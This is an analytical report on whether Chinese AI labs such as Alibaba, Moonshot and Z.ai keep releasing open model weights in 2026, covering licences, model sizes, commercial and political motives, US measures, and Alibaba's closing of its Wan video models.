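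Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 without opening even the ordinary API. The model was available to subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan and on coding platforms such as Trae and Qoder. Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported that the API would open after a safety evaluation. Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026) quotes Z.ai's plan to open the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening". Z.ai gave no date for this, so the commitment is weaker than its promise for GLM-5.3.

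These delays do little harm to independent developers. Hardly any of them could run K3 on the day its weights came out, and anyone planning to fine-tune it lost at most 11 days. The delays hurt rival hosts, which cannot sell access to a new model while interest in it is highest.

### Alibaba opens and closes its flagships

In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-Max for download, writing in the model card that it was bringing a Max-class model to open release "for the first time". Alibaba had kept its other Max models for its own services, including Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, Qwen3-Max that September and Qwen3.7-Max in 2026. The weights of the next flagship, Qwen4-Max, are also closed. Stan, reporting its launch on 16 November 2026, contrasted this with earlier Qwen flagships, which is accurate for Qwen3.8-Max but misleading for the ones before it.

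The claim is more accurate if "flagship" means the largest model of each generation, whatever its name. Alibaba published the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 the same day it announced the model. By that definition, Alibaba has released the weights of two of its last six flagships.

Most of the dates and sizes below come from a release list that Qwen keeps on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

| Flagship | Launch | Flagship's weights | Open sizes, in billions of parameters |
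|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 30, 32, 80, 235 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16 February 2026 | Same day | 0.8, 2, 4, 9, 27, 35, 122, 397 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Spring 2026 | Closed | 27, 35 |
| Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.7-Plus | By June 2026 | Closed | None |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | 12 August | 27, 125, 2,400 |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed | 35, with more promised |

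Alibaba added no new general-purpose language model to the GitHub list between 22 April and 12 August, a gap of 112 days. It released Qwen3.7 during the months the list covers, but no model of that name appears there. The Executive Brief's *Alibaba’s $0.40 Qwen moves closed, multimodal AI closer to every workflow* reported that Qwen3.7-Plus came with a closed commercial licence. The list ends on 14 August and covers only general-purpose models from Qwen3-Next onwards. It omits the 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has its own page on Hugging Face.

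By then, some observers had concluded that Alibaba was turning away from open weights. In April, AI Central argued that the company's most advanced commercial models had moved ahead of its open ones, citing Qwen3.6-Plus, which Alibaba was distributing through a paid platform for businesses.

Staff departures seemed to support this reading. Lin Junyang, the Qwen team's technical lead and best-known public face, announced in early March 2026 that he was stepping down, days after Alibaba published the last small Qwen3.5 models. Other senior researchers left around the same time. Alibaba did not release the weights of its next flagship, Qwen3.6-Plus.

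The departures do not explain which flagships Alibaba opened. It kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while Lin was leading the technical work, and it opened its largest model ever five months after he left. The departures may still have affected how much the team could publish or how well it dealt with outside developers.

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max nine days after the model's launch, which Model Production's *Alibaba open-sources Qwen3.8-Max* dates to 3 August. The downloadable version offers less than the paid service. According to the model card, it reads only text and always reasons before it answers. The hosted version also accepts images, can answer without reasoning, includes built-in tools and handles a million tokens by default. The downloadable version handles 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to about a million. Moonshot, by contrast, kept image input in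 the version of K3 it published.

Alibaba then closed the flagship again with Qwen4-Max. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, but uses 71 billion per token instead of 95 billion, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). According to this Korean summary, the launch post doesn't mention weights for the Max model, only a plan to open smaller Qwen4 models. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that small and medium sizes would follow one after another. Alibaba began doing so within three weeks by releasing Qwen4-35B-A3B.

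Alibaba's promises of open weights deserve some caution. In February 2025 the Qwen team previewed a reasoning model, QwQ-Max, and said it would release it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Eighteen months later the team described Qwen3.8 as its first open release of a Max-class model, so it had never released the QwQ-Max weights. Alibaba has been more reliable in 2026. It released the Qwen3.8-Max weights as promised, and at the Qwen4 launch it at least did not lead people to expect the weights of a model it meant to keep closed.

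Developers still had a comparable open model, Kimi K3.1, after Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max. Stan reports Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 67.2 for Kimi K3.1 and 48.5 for Qwen4-Max. Qwen4-Max did better on other tests, and PyTorchKR counts it first among the compared models on four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published. A lab's decision to close its flagship matters much less while another lab is releasing an open model about as good.

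### What the new licences require

A downloaded model is useful to a company only if the licence allows what the company wants to do with it. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 under an MIT licence modified to require any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, still classes the licence as permissive in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*.

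The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps the display rule and adds a stricter one for "Model as a Service" businesses, which let customers run or fine-tune a model and control its inputs, usually through an API. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3, or anything made from K3, commercially. The $20 million counts all of the group's revenue, not just revenue from K3. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

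Companies of any size can still use K3 internally without an agreement. They can also use it through Moonshot's own products or Moonshot-certified hosts. Willison credits Moonshot with calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".

Two weeks later, Alibaba was reportedly planning a similar scheme. On 7 August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) relayed a Chinese report that Alibaba wanted a share of what large commercial users earned from its next open model. Alibaba had not yet set the percentage. Until then, companies that ran Qwen in their own data centres had generally paid Alibaba nothing.

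The published licence does not set a revenue-sharing percentage. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, another article on DeepLearning.AI's site, businesses that sell model access or coding assistants built on Qwen3.8-Max need a separate licence once their annual revenue passes $50 million. Any revenue sharing would therefore be in contracts that Alibaba negotiates privately. The report was right that Alibaba intended to charge large resellers, but the public terms do not confirm how.

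Alibaba does not release all its smaller models on easier terms. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) describes a split between a free small model and a restricted large one, which fits Qwen3.8-27B but not the 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A user posted the text of Qwen's "Community License 1.0" on Flash-Next's discussion page, below a thread asking why the model was not under Apache 2.0. That licence covers the same kinds of business as the Max licence but has no revenue threshold, so it applies to companies of any size.

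| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Display rule for very large products |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Nobody | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Sellers of model access with revenue above $20 million a year | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Sellers of model access, or of coding and office assistants, with revenue above $50 million a year | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | The same kinds of business at any revenue | Yes |
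| Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4 | Nobody | No |

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one of these models, builds a standalone coding assistant around it and earns $300 a month from subscriptions. K3's licence allows this because the revenue is far below $20 million a year, and the licences for Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B allow it too. Flash-Next's licence requires Alibaba's permission first. Alibaba may never pursue anyone that small, but a careful developer would still choose Qwen3.8-27B. All of these licences let the developer publish the fine-tune for others to download, as long as the original notices stay attached.

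Z.ai is targeting a few very large companies with its licence for GLM-5.3. The model page, *GLM-5.3*, lists a custom licence, which noze describes as almost identical to MIT except for one clause that applies above $10 billion. The smaller *GLM-5.3-Flash*, with 320 billion parameters, has a plain MIT licence. In October Yicai reported that Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, had added GLM-5.3 and would share revenue with Z.ai according to use, even though anyone can download the model's weights.

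Restrictive licence terms are not new either. In September 2024, Qwen (2024) released the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 under a research licence that rules out commercial use. For a hobbyist with a small business, that was a worse restriction than anything in the K3 licence, because the model runs on a laptop. Alibaba later used Apache 2.0 for the main Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, so its licences, much like its flagship releases, have shifted between more and less open.

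Independent developers feel the new terms mostly through prices. Those who cannot run K3 at home can rent it from a host, and competition between hosts normally pushes the price below what the lab charges. On the day Moonshot published the weights, OpenRouter listed K3 from seven providers. Willison found that most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The agreements that large hosts now have to sign may be one reason, and another may be that a model of this size is expensive to run. However, first-day prices are weak evidence of where prices will settle.

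### Retreat, fluctuation or split?

Baidu retreated from open weights when it moved from ERNIE 4.5 to ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek and Moonshot have not done the same, as DeepSeek has not tightened its terms and Moonshot released its two largest models in the second half of 2026. MiniMax's position is less clear. According to Yicai, it launched M3.1-Flash-Preview in September, but a preview launch does not show whether it will release the weights.

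Alibaba comes closest to the settled split that many people see, in which labs give away small models and sell large ones. In three of the six rounds in the table, it closed the flagship and opened smaller models. In two it opened everything or nearly everything, and in one it opened nothing. Closed flagships look like Alibaba's usual practice, with Qwen3.8-Max an exception, so closing Qwen4-Max was less of a turning point than the coverage suggested. It could still be the start of a more lasting change, because Alibaba had just built a system for licensing its flagship and chose not to use it to charge for Qwen4-Max.

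Moonshot releases the weights of its flagship models, but its main Kimi models have had a trillion parameters or more since K2, so it offers little that people can run at home. Z.ai's smaller open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, is also too big for a home computer. Hobbyists therefore have to consider model size as well as which labs still release weights.

The next table shows how much memory each model's weights need at 4-bit precision. For K3, it lists the size of the published files, 1.56 terabytes, because they already use only about four and a half bits for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters.

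| Model | Memory for the weights | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5 GB | A good gaming graphics card |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 17.5 GB | A top gaming graphics card |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | About 90 GB | A workstation or Mac with 128 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 160 GB | A workstation with 256 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 800 GB | A data-centre server |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,200 GB | A data-centre server |
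| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | More than one data-centre server |

The server here has eight Nvidia B200 chips, with roughly 1.5 terabytes of memory in total. The figure for Flash-Next includes a lookup table for short runs of words, which the cloud company Vultr puts at 51 billion parameters on top of the model's 125 billion. Flash-Next uses only 6 billion parameters per token, so a machine with enough memory could run it at a useful speed.

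Flagship models have become too large for hobbyists to run, and this has happened faster than labs have stopped releasing the weights. In April 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model available, with 1.6 trillion parameters. The Decoder put Kimi K2.6 at 1.1 trillion and GLM-5.1 at 754 billion. Three months later, K3 had 2.8 trillion. According to Yicai, Z.ai's next model will also be significantly larger. Whether Qwen4-Max is open or closed makes no direct difference to someone with one graphics card.

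Releasing a flagship's weights can indirectly help developers who cannot run the model, because they can still train on its output. Prime Intellect and the developer who fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B both trained on the output of large open models. A lab can hide the reasoning of an API-only flagship or withdraw the model in the middle of a developer's project, but it can do neither once it has published the weights.

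What a hobbyist can run at home depends mostly on whether Alibaba opens its models of 35 billion parameters or fewer. When Alibaba splits its releases, as it did with Qwen3.6 and Qwen4, a hobbyist with a good graphics card gets a strong new model and can ignore the flagship. When it opens nothing, as with Qwen3.7, the hobbyist can keep using the previous generation, because nobody can take back downloaded weights. Such a gap also keeps fine-tunes useful for longer. The $200 fine-tune that lost money on a six-week schedule would have had 16 weeks before the next Qwen base arrived.

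The range of sizes has narrowed more steadily than anything else in the record. Qwen3.5 came in eight sizes, four of them below 10 billion parameters. Qwen3.6 came in two sizes and Qwen3.8 in three, all with at least 27 billion. The last general-purpose Qwen models under 27 billion parameters on the GitHub list date from 2 March 2026. People who use ordinary laptops or fine-tune on a single cheap graphics card have therefore been working from the same small Qwen models for nine months, while the larger ones went through several generations. Independent developers rely on Qwen most at these sizes. Alibaba has promised small and medium Qwen4 models. For most hobbyists, whether any of them has fewer than 10 billion parameters matters more than whether Qwen4-Max ever becomes available to download.

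## Why do the labs give weights away, and what pushes them to stop?

Chinese labs have fairly durable reasons to give away small models, which cost little to train and bring in users and recognition. Their reasons for giving away flagships are less durable. Moonshot and Z.ai released the weights of theirs largely because they had too few chips to serve everyone and because many foreign customers would not use a Chinese service. Moonshot now wants a share of what other companies earn from its models.

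Labs seldom explain why they released a particular model, and executives like to make their choices sound far-sighted. But each proposed motive implies which labs should open which models, so it can be checked against the record of releases. This test is rough because only about six labs matter here and several motives imply the same releases.

### Chips and cloud computing

A lab that sells access to a model needs enough chips to serve all its customers. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve customers with their own chips. American export controls have restricted China's supply of advanced chips since 2022. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

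Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. After the weights came out, at least ten companies began selling access to K3, according to 腾讯科技's Chinese analysis, *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成*. Many of them run the model on their own hardware at their own expense.

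Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, reject the chip explanation. They argue that if it were right, labs with few chips would publish their weights and labs with many would sell access. But Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, publishes more open models than anyone. The paper also cites evidence of idle computing capacity at Chinese cloud providers.

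However, they are counting releases of every size. A 4-billion-parameter model needs so little hardware that a chip shortage is no reason to open it or close it. If we look only at flagships, the labs with their own clouds are the ones that tend to keep them closed:

| Lab | Sells cloud computing | What it has done with flagship weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Opened two of the last six |
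| Baidu | Yes | Opened ERNIE 4.5, kept ERNIE 5.0 closed |
| ByteDance | Yes | Kept Doubao closed |
| DeepSeek | No | Opened V3, R1 and V4 |
| Moonshot AI | No | Opened every main Kimi model since K2 |
| Z.ai | No | Opened GLM-5.2 and 5.3, has promised 5.4 |

Some questions remain open. In August DeepSeek offered an updated V4-Pro only through its API, and Willison (2026) could not confirm whether it planned to release the weights. Tencent also has a cloud business, and one of its open-weight models was among the five most used on OpenRouter in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. The table also can't separate the effect of a chip shortage from the effect of having no cloud to sell, because the same labs have both problems.

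Moonshot's timing suggests it wanted sales as well as the use of other companies' chips. It withheld K3's weights for 11 days, even while turning subscribers away. It may have spent part of that time preparing hosts, since one of them, Modal, worked with Moonshot to support the model from the day the weights came out.

A lab with no spare chips can still earn money from its model if another company hosts it and shares the revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers want to spend $100 on K3 and that serving them costs $60 in computing. Moonshot would make $40 if it had the chips. Without them it would make nothing by itself, but a host that paid it 30 per cent of the revenue would give it $30. If the licence let the host sell the model without paying Moonshot, Moonshot would get only publicity.

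Alibaba has a different commercial reason to publish weights: it can rent computers to the people who use them. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open source increases demand for AI, and with it demand for training and running models. In 2026 he said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open ones, unlike companies such as Alibaba that also own the cloud. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this growth to developers who built on Qwen, but the total also includes sales of closed models and ordinary computing, so it can't confirm their claim. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a similar strategy of giving away the weights and selling related products and services.

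A free model can run on anyone's cloud. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and Airbnb has paid Chinese developers nothing. A cloud company therefore has a reason to keep its best model for its own customers. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks this is the most likely reason Alibaba closed the strongest version of Qwen3.6.

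Cheung and Wang cite a Chinese press report from January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release the weights in full, while managers prioritized API revenue. Alibaba gives away small models and keeps most of its flagships closed, which looks like a compromise between the two positions and also makes sense as a sales strategy.

### Foreign customers and reputation

A Chinese lab may have to publish its weights to get foreign customers. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, made this point in an interview for ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*, which Cheung and Wang quote. He said that if a Chinese company offers Americans only an online service, "people just don't accept your API". Z.ai's flagship was closed in 2024, but the company switched to open weights after DeepSeek released R1. According to Interconnected's *Kimi’s Tightrope*, Moonshot's first Kimi model was also closed,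 and it attracted so little interest that the company opened the next ones.

If this is the motive, labs that need foreign business should release their flagships openly, and labs with a large market at home should keep theirs closed, which fits ByteDance and its Doubao service. The motive also explains how the models got into companies like DoorDash, which has deployed 25 Chinese model families. But DoorDash has paid the developers nothing either, so a lab that wins users by overcoming distrust still needs a way to charge them.

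Open models also make a lab famous. Li said that Z.ai's leaders realised they could become well known and still earn something through the API: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." Liang gave a less commercial reason in a 2024 interview, calling open source a matter of culture that "earns us respect". Webster adds that DeepSeek's success showed other startups how much attention an open release could bring when they were looking for investors and staff.

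Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, changed his mind about releasing weights. In March 2024 he said that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to open it, and that companies that were behind were more likely to do so. By August 2025, after Moonshot had released K2, he called openness partly a belief and partly a market strategy. He did not think it improved the base model, but he thought it could bring in customers later, such as a startup that trains a legal agent on K2 with its own tools. So at least one lab considers independent developers in its commercial strategy, if only as future customers or as suppliers to future customers.

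If labs released weights mainly to become famous, they would become less generous as they became better known. Moonshot did, adding a fee for large hosts to K3's licence once it had people's attention. But DeepSeek, which was the most famous of these labs after R1, still released V4 under the MIT licence more than a year later.

### Cutting rivals' prices

Good free models make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge high prices for theirs. Axios quotes Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, as saying that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many routine tasks. Kotasthane and colleagues describe this as an old technology industry strategy of giving away what a competitor sells.

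A lab can undercut American prices with a cheap API, without publishing weights. Alibaba, for example, priced Qwen3.8-Max at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens overseas, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). Open weights add competition among hosts, which should push prices lower still. But Moonshot asks hosts for a share of their revenue, which a lab seeking the lowest possible price would not do. DeepSeek's MIT licence fits the aim of lowering prices much better.

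Open releases also create a free-rider problem. If DeepSeek's release forces OpenAI to cut its prices, every Chinese lab benefits, but only DeepSeek gives up the sales. Shared research has the same problem. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese startup 01.AI, compares the labs to a study group that learns from each member's public releases. Each member would learn nearly as much if it kept its own best work private. These benefits are a better reason for a government to want open models than for one company to pay for them.

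### What the Chinese government has asked for

Official Chinese documents encourage open source in general terms. Webster points out that the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the 2017 national AI plan, which predates modern language models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". In a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. *At WIC Wuzhen, China Makes the Case for Owning AI* (2026), a column on a state website, reported that the theme of November's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen was "Open Source and Openness".

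None of these statements orders a company to publish its weights. Provinces offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cost of renting computers to train models, but a lab can use them whether or not it releases the model's weights. Stanford HAI concluded in December 2025 that state support was a substantial but not the only cause of the success of open-weight models, and that there was no guarantee the support would continue.

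The Chinese government has its own reasons to favor open weights. Cheung and Wang argue that they let officials, banks and the army run models offline on sensitive data, without a supplier who could cut off access. This doesn't explain public releases, since labs could share weights with Chinese institutions privately. Two other benefits require public release. Any Chinese chipmaker can adapt its hardware to a published model, and developing countries that adopt Chinese models may also adopt Chinese technical standards.

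Credible reporting from July 2026 suggests that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models, contrary to a rumour that month that it required labs to release them openly. Officials led by the Ministry of Commerce had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to a Reuters report relayed in ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). The sources said the measures might apply only to future models and might never take effect. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that regulators had asked leading companies whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights freely, as Kotasthane and colleagues relate. Alibaba also launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model in November, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement to publish.

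Chinese scholars have made more specific proposals. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control:

- Developers would register basic open models with the authorities.
- Frontier models would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Models that bear directly on national security would generally stay closed.

Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is converging on a system like this, although they acknowledge that it has not reached legislation. Webster's view that the government has not decided seems better supported, because so far the ministry has only held talks and the scholars have only made proposals. He writes that the government could stop a release if it wanted to, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk.

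Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions from late 2028, such as six-month delays before foreigners can download a flagship, licences for the largest models, or downloads with some abilities removed. Labs already impose milder versions of all three for their own reasons. Moonshot delays its weights by about two weeks, Alibaba licenses large resellers, and the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max cannot read images. Any government restrictions might therefore be hard to tell from ordinary business decisions at first.

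### Who pays for a flagship

Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026, ten times what Arcee spent on its four models. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $294,000 for R1 covers only further training of a base model it already had. Other companies can earn money from an open-weight model without paying for its training.

Moonshot has responded by trying to charge the companies that host its models. In August it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of what they earned from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Smaller hosts had already signed, including the Chinese company Chinasoft and the American host DigitalOcean, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. Neither disclosed its percentage.

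Investors add to the pressure, because those whom an open release helped to attract eventually want to know how it makes money. Moonshot is preparing to sell shares to the public, and the congressional report describes leading Chinese developers as running heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Z.ai has a harder problem than Alibaba because it has no cloud business, so the model itself has to be the selling point, as its manager explained in AI Proem's *First Chinese LLM to IPO*.

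Instead of closing its models, a lab can earn revenue by charging hosts while it keeps publishing weights, but this brings a legal risk. The American government may have difficulty banning the use of a model that anyone can download without a contract. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks courts might treat such a download as a protected exchange of information. Washington has more ways to block a business deal, such as a contract with Moonshot.

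If Washington blocked these deals, Moonshot would have to either let American hosts use its models for free or withhold its weights. Hobbyists don't need a contract, so the block would affect them only if Moonshot withheld the weights.

### Safety

A lab cannot recall weights once it has published them, and users can remove the safeguards. The congressional report puts the cost of removing them from a strong model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Z.ai cited safety as the reason for its recent delays, but a delay also gives a lab more time to sell access without competition, so it is unclear from the delays alone which reason mattered more.

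In August Webster argued that Beijing would step in only if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. He thought officials were fairly relaxed because American labs would probably meet any new danger first, and because an attacker would need skill and computing power as well as a model. American and British government testers then rated Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking. He wondered what would happen if a Chinese release were as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic had at first offered only to organisations it trusted.

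Something close to that happened within weeks. According to the congressional report, an American lab reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at about the level of Mythos Preview. The lab competes with Z.ai, and the committees behind the report wanted to make a case against Chinese models, but the US standards agency NIST also said the model was the most capable open-weight one so far at hacking. Beijing did not respond with a public ban. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and Z.ai still promises to release GLM-5.4's. Either the government's threshold is above Mythos's level, or it will act only after an incident that harms China.

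### American measures

Cheung and Wang write that the US government has no legal tool to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. Its measures affect the supply of open models indirectly, through chips, training methods and customers.

The measure aimed most directly at training, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Chinese labs had used these data centres to get access to Nvidia's chips without importing them. Moonshot expects the usual six-month gap between its major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). K2 and K3 were already a year apart, so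 the sources must be counting versions in between, such as K2.6.

The same sources said that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of them said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

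A lab that is short of chips for serving customers has more reason to let others host its model. A lab that is short of chips for training makes fewer models, and each one matters more to its income. The November rule affects chips for both uses, so labs could make fewer flagships but be no less willing to open them. They could also charge more for each one.

The second pressure concerns distillation, which here means training on a rival's outputs without permission. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory on Chinese labs. According to The Next Web, it accused six companies of distillation, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The congressional report describes developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. In July the White House science adviser, Michael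 Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make K3. Kotasthane and colleagues mention that K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude. This suggests that some of its training text came from Claude but does not show how Moonshot got it.

Distillation affects release decisions because it makes training cheaper, and a lab can more easily afford to give away a model that was cheap to make. American labs have become better at preventing it. One of The Business Times' sources said these safeguards had partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). All of this comes from anonymous sources. No one has shown how much a Chinese model's quality depends on distillation, and people familiar with Chinese developers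 told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

The third measure is only advice so far. On 20 November the Republican chairs of the two House committees published their report, which compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. They warn that companies will find the models hard to remove, and DoorDash told them that replacing one embedded model could take six months. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

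The chairs call open release a deliberate state strategy to create dependence, and say that China has begun to charge for it. Their evidence for intent includes the State Council's wording and a description by researchers at a state academy. The new licences fit their account, but a startup's need for revenue before it sells shares would explain them just as well. If American companies stopped using Chinese models, the labs would lose much of the foreign business that made openness worthwhile.

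### Which motives are likely to last

The table gives a judgement of how strongly each motive supports open release, and what could weaken it.

| Motive | Small models | Flagships | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few chips to serve customers | Hardly matters | Strong for startups | More chips, or customers who accept delays |
| Foreign distrust of Chinese services | Moderate | Strong | American limits on using Chinese models |
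| Selling cloud computing | Strong, except for the smallest | Usually favours closing | Rival clouds hosting the same model |
| Recruiting and reputation | Strong | Strong while a lab is little known | Fame, and investors who want revenue |
| Undercutting rivals' prices | Weak | Moderate | Cheap closed models, which do the same job |
| State encouragement | Moderate | Moderate | A security incident or export controls |

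For flagships, the two strongest motives for releasing weights depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing, and the third tends to weaken as a lab succeeds. These motives mostly apply to the startups. Alibaba has enough chips and customers to sell its flagship directly, so its release of Qwen3.8-Max's weights is harder to explain than its decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. One possible reason for the release is competition, since Moonshot had published K3 a week before Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max.

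Almost none of the pressures to stop apply to small models, which cost far less to train, earn little for any host, and are less dangerous. They also account for most of the downloads that Alibaba advertises. A company that builds on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen may well rent a cloud server to run it, but someone who runs a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop rents nothing. Below about 10 billion parameters, where hobbyists depend on Qwen most, reputation and developers' familiarity with the brand are almost the only reasons to release models. That may be why Alibaba has been slowest to renew those sizes.

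## What happens to a community when its lab stops releasing?

When a lab stops publishing weights, developers can keep using the models they have already downloaded, and many do. A year after Alibaba released Wan 2.2, its last main video model with public weights, people were still downloading it heavily. But Alibaba's newer versions make longer and better videos, and nobody outside the company can run or modify them.

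Wan is a better test of how developers react to closure than Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba closed only in November 2026. Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its main Wan models in autumn 2025, so developers have had more than a year to respond. By contrast, developers began leaving Meta's Llama for Qwen while Meta was still releasing new versions.

### How Alibaba closed Wan

Wan makes short videos from a written description or a still picture. Alibaba (2025) released the weights of four Wan 2.1 models on 26 February 2025, in sizes of 1.3 and 14 billion parameters. Hobbyists took them up at once, and people were making pornography with the model within about 24 hours, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*.

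Wan 2.2 followed on 28 July 2025 and worked in ComfyUI the same day, as ComfyUI Wiki's *WAN2.2 Open Source Version Released and ComfyUI Native Support in Day 0* (2025) reported. ComfyUI users make a video by connecting boxes called nodes. One node loads the model, another adds an adapter, and another holds the prompt. Anyone can write new nodes, so a hobbyist can improve one step without changing the rest. Comfy, the company behind the program, lists 150,000 GitHub stars on its website, *Professional Control of Visual AI*.

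Then the releases split:

| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 26 February 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Wan 2.2 | 28 July 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Wan 2.5 | About September 2025 | None |
| Wan 2.6 | About December 2025 | None |
| Wan 2.7 | April 2026 | None |
| Wan-Dancer | July 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Wan 3.0 | 6 August 2026 (public test) | None |
| Wan-Animate-2 | 7 August 2026 | Apache 2.0 |

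*Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?* (Atlas Cloud, 2026) is the fullest check of what Alibaba has published. On 20 August 2026, it counted 27 models on Wan's official Hugging Face page and six projects on its GitHub page, none with a version number above 2.2. Atlas Cloud sells access to hosted video models, so it gains if readers conclude that they have to rent, but anyone can repeat the count. News reports are consistent with it. *阿里云Wan3.0视频生成模型开启公测* (DoNews, 2026) and *阿里巴巴推出视频大模型Wan3.0* (文少, 2026) list only online services and API prices for Wan 3.0.

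Alibaba did not answer a request for comment when The Decoder reported that Wan 2.5 was not open. The website AI Productivity reported, without a clear date, that Alibaba had promised to keep opening new versions of both Qwen and Wan. If so, it had not kept the promise for any of the four numbered Wan versions after 2.2.

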